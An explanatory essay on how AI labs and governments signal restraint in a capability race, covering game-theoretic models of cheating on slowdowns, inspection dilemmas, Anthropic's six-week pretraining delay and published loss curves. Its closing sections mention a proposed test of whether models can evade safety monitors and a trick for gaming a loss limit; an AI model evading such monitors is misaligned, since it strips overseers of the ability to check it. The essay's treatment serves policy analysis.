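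Then an American lab reveals a much stronger model, and the rival raises its first two estimates to 90% and 80%. The combined chance is now 36%, although the rival has learned nothing new about American intentions. To get back to 30%, the United States would have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance that America would use the power, from 50% to below 42%. A lab's reveal can therefore leave its government needing to reassure the rival. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

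### Cheating before anyone notices

Rivals that trust each other's aims may still worry about falling behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability the world can handle, rises at a steady rate slower than racing speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

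If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and both racing flat out is not. At levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In the more cautious pattern, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits. So if a smaller lab sped up after a leader paused, that would not prove that the pause had failed.

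Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, which gives a cheater time to build a lead. In an invented example, two equally advanced labs agree to advance 0.4 units a month, though each could advance 1. A lab that secretly races gains 0.6 units a month on its rival. Once the rival finds out, it races too, and the gap stops growing. The cheater gains 3 for each unit of lead and loses 6 when the agreement ends.

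| Deployment lag | Lead when the rival finds out | Value of the lead | Net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 | 1.8 | −4.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 10.8 | 4.8 |

A lab gains by cheating once the lag passes about three months and ten days, and the agreement can then collapse even though neither lab has become greedier or more reckless. Labs that want a slowdown to last therefore have a reason to report on models they have not released.

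Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* examines how the speed of monitoring affects a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and so cannot punish a rival that continues. Each firm wants to stop only if the other does, so a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and follows. Quick monitoring would help by reducing this loss.

Monitoring doesn't help if the rival would rather win than pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls it subversion when the leading country fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the country behind fears it less and sees a chance to overtake. Announcing a pause to such a rival lets it know when to speed up. In the same model, countries are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. A lab that publishes impressive results to show why a slowdown is urgent may reduce that doubt, and so make countries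 less willing to pause.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections meant to prevent cheating often fail because the information that proves a state is complying may also help an enemy attack it, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who could confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons could also help the United States find targets, and Iraq obstructed them.

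Suppose a state's openness runs from 0 to 10. If its rival needs at least 6 to detect cheating, and the state becomes too vulnerable above 4, no inspection will satisfy both, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons. A deal becomes possible if the rival can detect cheating with less information, or if the state can reveal more without becoming too vulnerable.

In 1972, satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. It covered launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, because each side could count them from space. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and neither had to let inspectors onto its bases. But satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides kept adding them.

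Satellites can photograph data centres too, and a site's size and power supply limit how much computing it can do. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system in which each company would log all its computing work, sort it into research on capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing in a race and 20% in a slowdown.

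A rival would learn from these totals whether the company was holding back, but not how it trained its models. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%.

A more basic problem is that the most important progress may not need much computing. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much work in three months, and the largest companies have many times that number. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another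 commenter replied that the statement covered only most of the models, so the strongest might have needed more. Even so, inspectors would have to watch many more sites than if every advanced model needed an enormous one.

The alternative is to put inspectors inside the company. In September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed this but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

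METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn shows how such an arrangement can ease Coe and Vaynman's dilemma. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew where they had to rely on its judgement. A competitor deciding whether to slow down might want more than the judgement of METR, which reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

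A less intrusive practice is to give notice. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Labs could announce the start of each large training run. False announcements would be hard to detect without inspectors, but labs that announced honestly would reveal little about how their models work.

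### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits Altman's remark on 1 September about slowing models for safety work. But a company that withholds a trained model loses sales without necessarily slowing its research, because its staff can keep using the model. Withholding also lengthens the deployment lag, so competitors know less about the company's position. They could easily conclude that OpenAI had something much better than it was selling, and speed up their own work.

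The hold was also short. By 22 November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full passage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

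Some headlines did not make clear that Anthropic had delayed pretraining. Fortune's story by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a delayed release, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentioned pretraining only in the text. The difference matters to a rival because Anthropic could already have been using the stronger model if it had delayed only the release, but with pretraining delayed, that model did not yet exist.

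#### Was the delay costly?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Figures from OpenAI support his view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the newer pace, six weeks brings about as much improvement as ten months did at the earlier one.

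Anthropic probably lost much less than that. Its researchers could use the six weeks to find better training methods for the January run, and the company had unreleased models that it could develop or sell in the meantime. A lab that was not ready to start in November would have lost nothing by waiting. The same doubt applied to Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot early.

Anthropic's shares also jumped on the news, according to Nolan's headline. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier in a share sale that raised $81 billion. Investors apparently rewarded the company for a signal that was supposed to be costly.

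The delay may have hurt the company despite the rise, since investors may have liked something else in the essay or assumed that a company with six weeks to spare had a comfortable lead. Suppose any lab gains 4 from announcing a delay. By actually delaying, a lab that cares only about winning loses 6, while a lab that also values the extra safety loses 3. The safety-minded lab would gain 1 overall and the other would lose 2, so a real delay still distinguishes the two. But either lab would gain 4 by announcing a delay and secretly training on schedule.

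The reward therefore makes verification more important. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm when the run starts. As a listed company, it could also be sued if it misled investors about its plans. A comment under StanislavKrym's post pointed to another sign of sincerity, that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Competitors could partly check this, since researchers publish papers and change employers.

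A large enough reward could slow the race without revealing anyone's motives. If the announcement were worth 7 to a lab whose delay outsiders could verify, even the lab that cared only about winning would delay. Amodei describes a similar effect, a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices because recruits and customers like them. He admits that although a company has more influence if it leads, leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the influence is worth the acceleration, because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

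#### How rivals responded

OpenAI joined the call for guardrails the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had already supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. Statements like these are easy to make, and none of them commits a company to delaying a particular model. A competitor might also have changed its training schedule without announcing it, but in the first days of December it was too early to tell.

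Chinese labs had less reason to be reassured. Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His plan calls for cooperating with China on safety while keeping limits on chip exports. A Chinese lab could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted to slow down only as far as its lead allowed.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. As a signal, a pause would require a much larger sacrifice than a six-week delay, but it is also the move that the subversion case warns about. The choice between a pause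 and a delay depends on how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, which a pause by itself would not reveal.

### What shared measurements would tell rivals

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models (lower is better), which labs usually guard closely (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

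OpenAI gave up some secrecy with the disclosure, but it also signaled rapid progress. Pachocki predicted further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. A competitor that trusted this forecast would learn roughly what loss to aim for, which could be a reason to hurry.

Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI's disclosure when he published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. His explanation is unusually clear evidence that one reveal caused another, but OpenAI's disclosure had not yet slowed any rival.

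#### One number is not enough

The two companies' curves are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, so each token is easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170, the one that splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss of 0.65. The second model appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone, though it predicts the text no better than the first. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fix this fairly easily by testing every company on the same data.

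A harder problem is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Companies improve a model after pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used to make this point. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

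| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worried that such a limit would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

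Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model's loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it might still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies would also accumulate methods they had discovered but could not use, and anyone who stole those methods or broke the limit could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it would give people more time and the industry could improve the rules later.

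#### Anthropic's proposal

Kaplan proposed three checks in place of a single limit on loss: measuring a model's capabilities after all its training, testing whether it can evade safety monitors, and estimating how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the labs would verify the results.

The capability score would help rivals most in judging who is ahead, especially if auditors ran the same tests at every lab. It would also shorten the deployment lag, because a lab could report a model's score without releasing the model. Kaplan's own charts, for example, included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, which Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve* (2026) drew attention to in China. The August model was already about four months old. The November model was far ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model,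 and competitors learned about it within weeks. Faster disclosure leaves less time for secret racing, but a lab that sees how far behind it is may decide to speed up.

Publishing the results of the test of whether a model can evade monitors would reveal more about the model's danger than about the lab's methods. If every lab had agreed to stop when a model failed the test, rivals could also learn from a published failure when to expect a pause. But a model that can fool its monitors is probably advanced, so publishing a failure would alert competitors to the lab's progress, as a safety warning would.

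A lab's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research would be the most valuable to a rival, because it helps predict where the lab will be in a year. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The speedup estimate is also the hardest to verify, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A lab that published a high figure to show why everyone should slow down would give its rivals a reason to automate their own research faster.

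None of the three would show that a lab was holding back. A score that stayed flat for six months could mean that the lab had slowed down, its research had failed, or it was keeping its best model from the testers. The computing figures that Anthropic proposed to publish in September would help distinguish these explanations. If auditors confirmed that the share of computing going to capabilities research had fallen from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, a rival would have evidence of restraint that a failed project could not produce.
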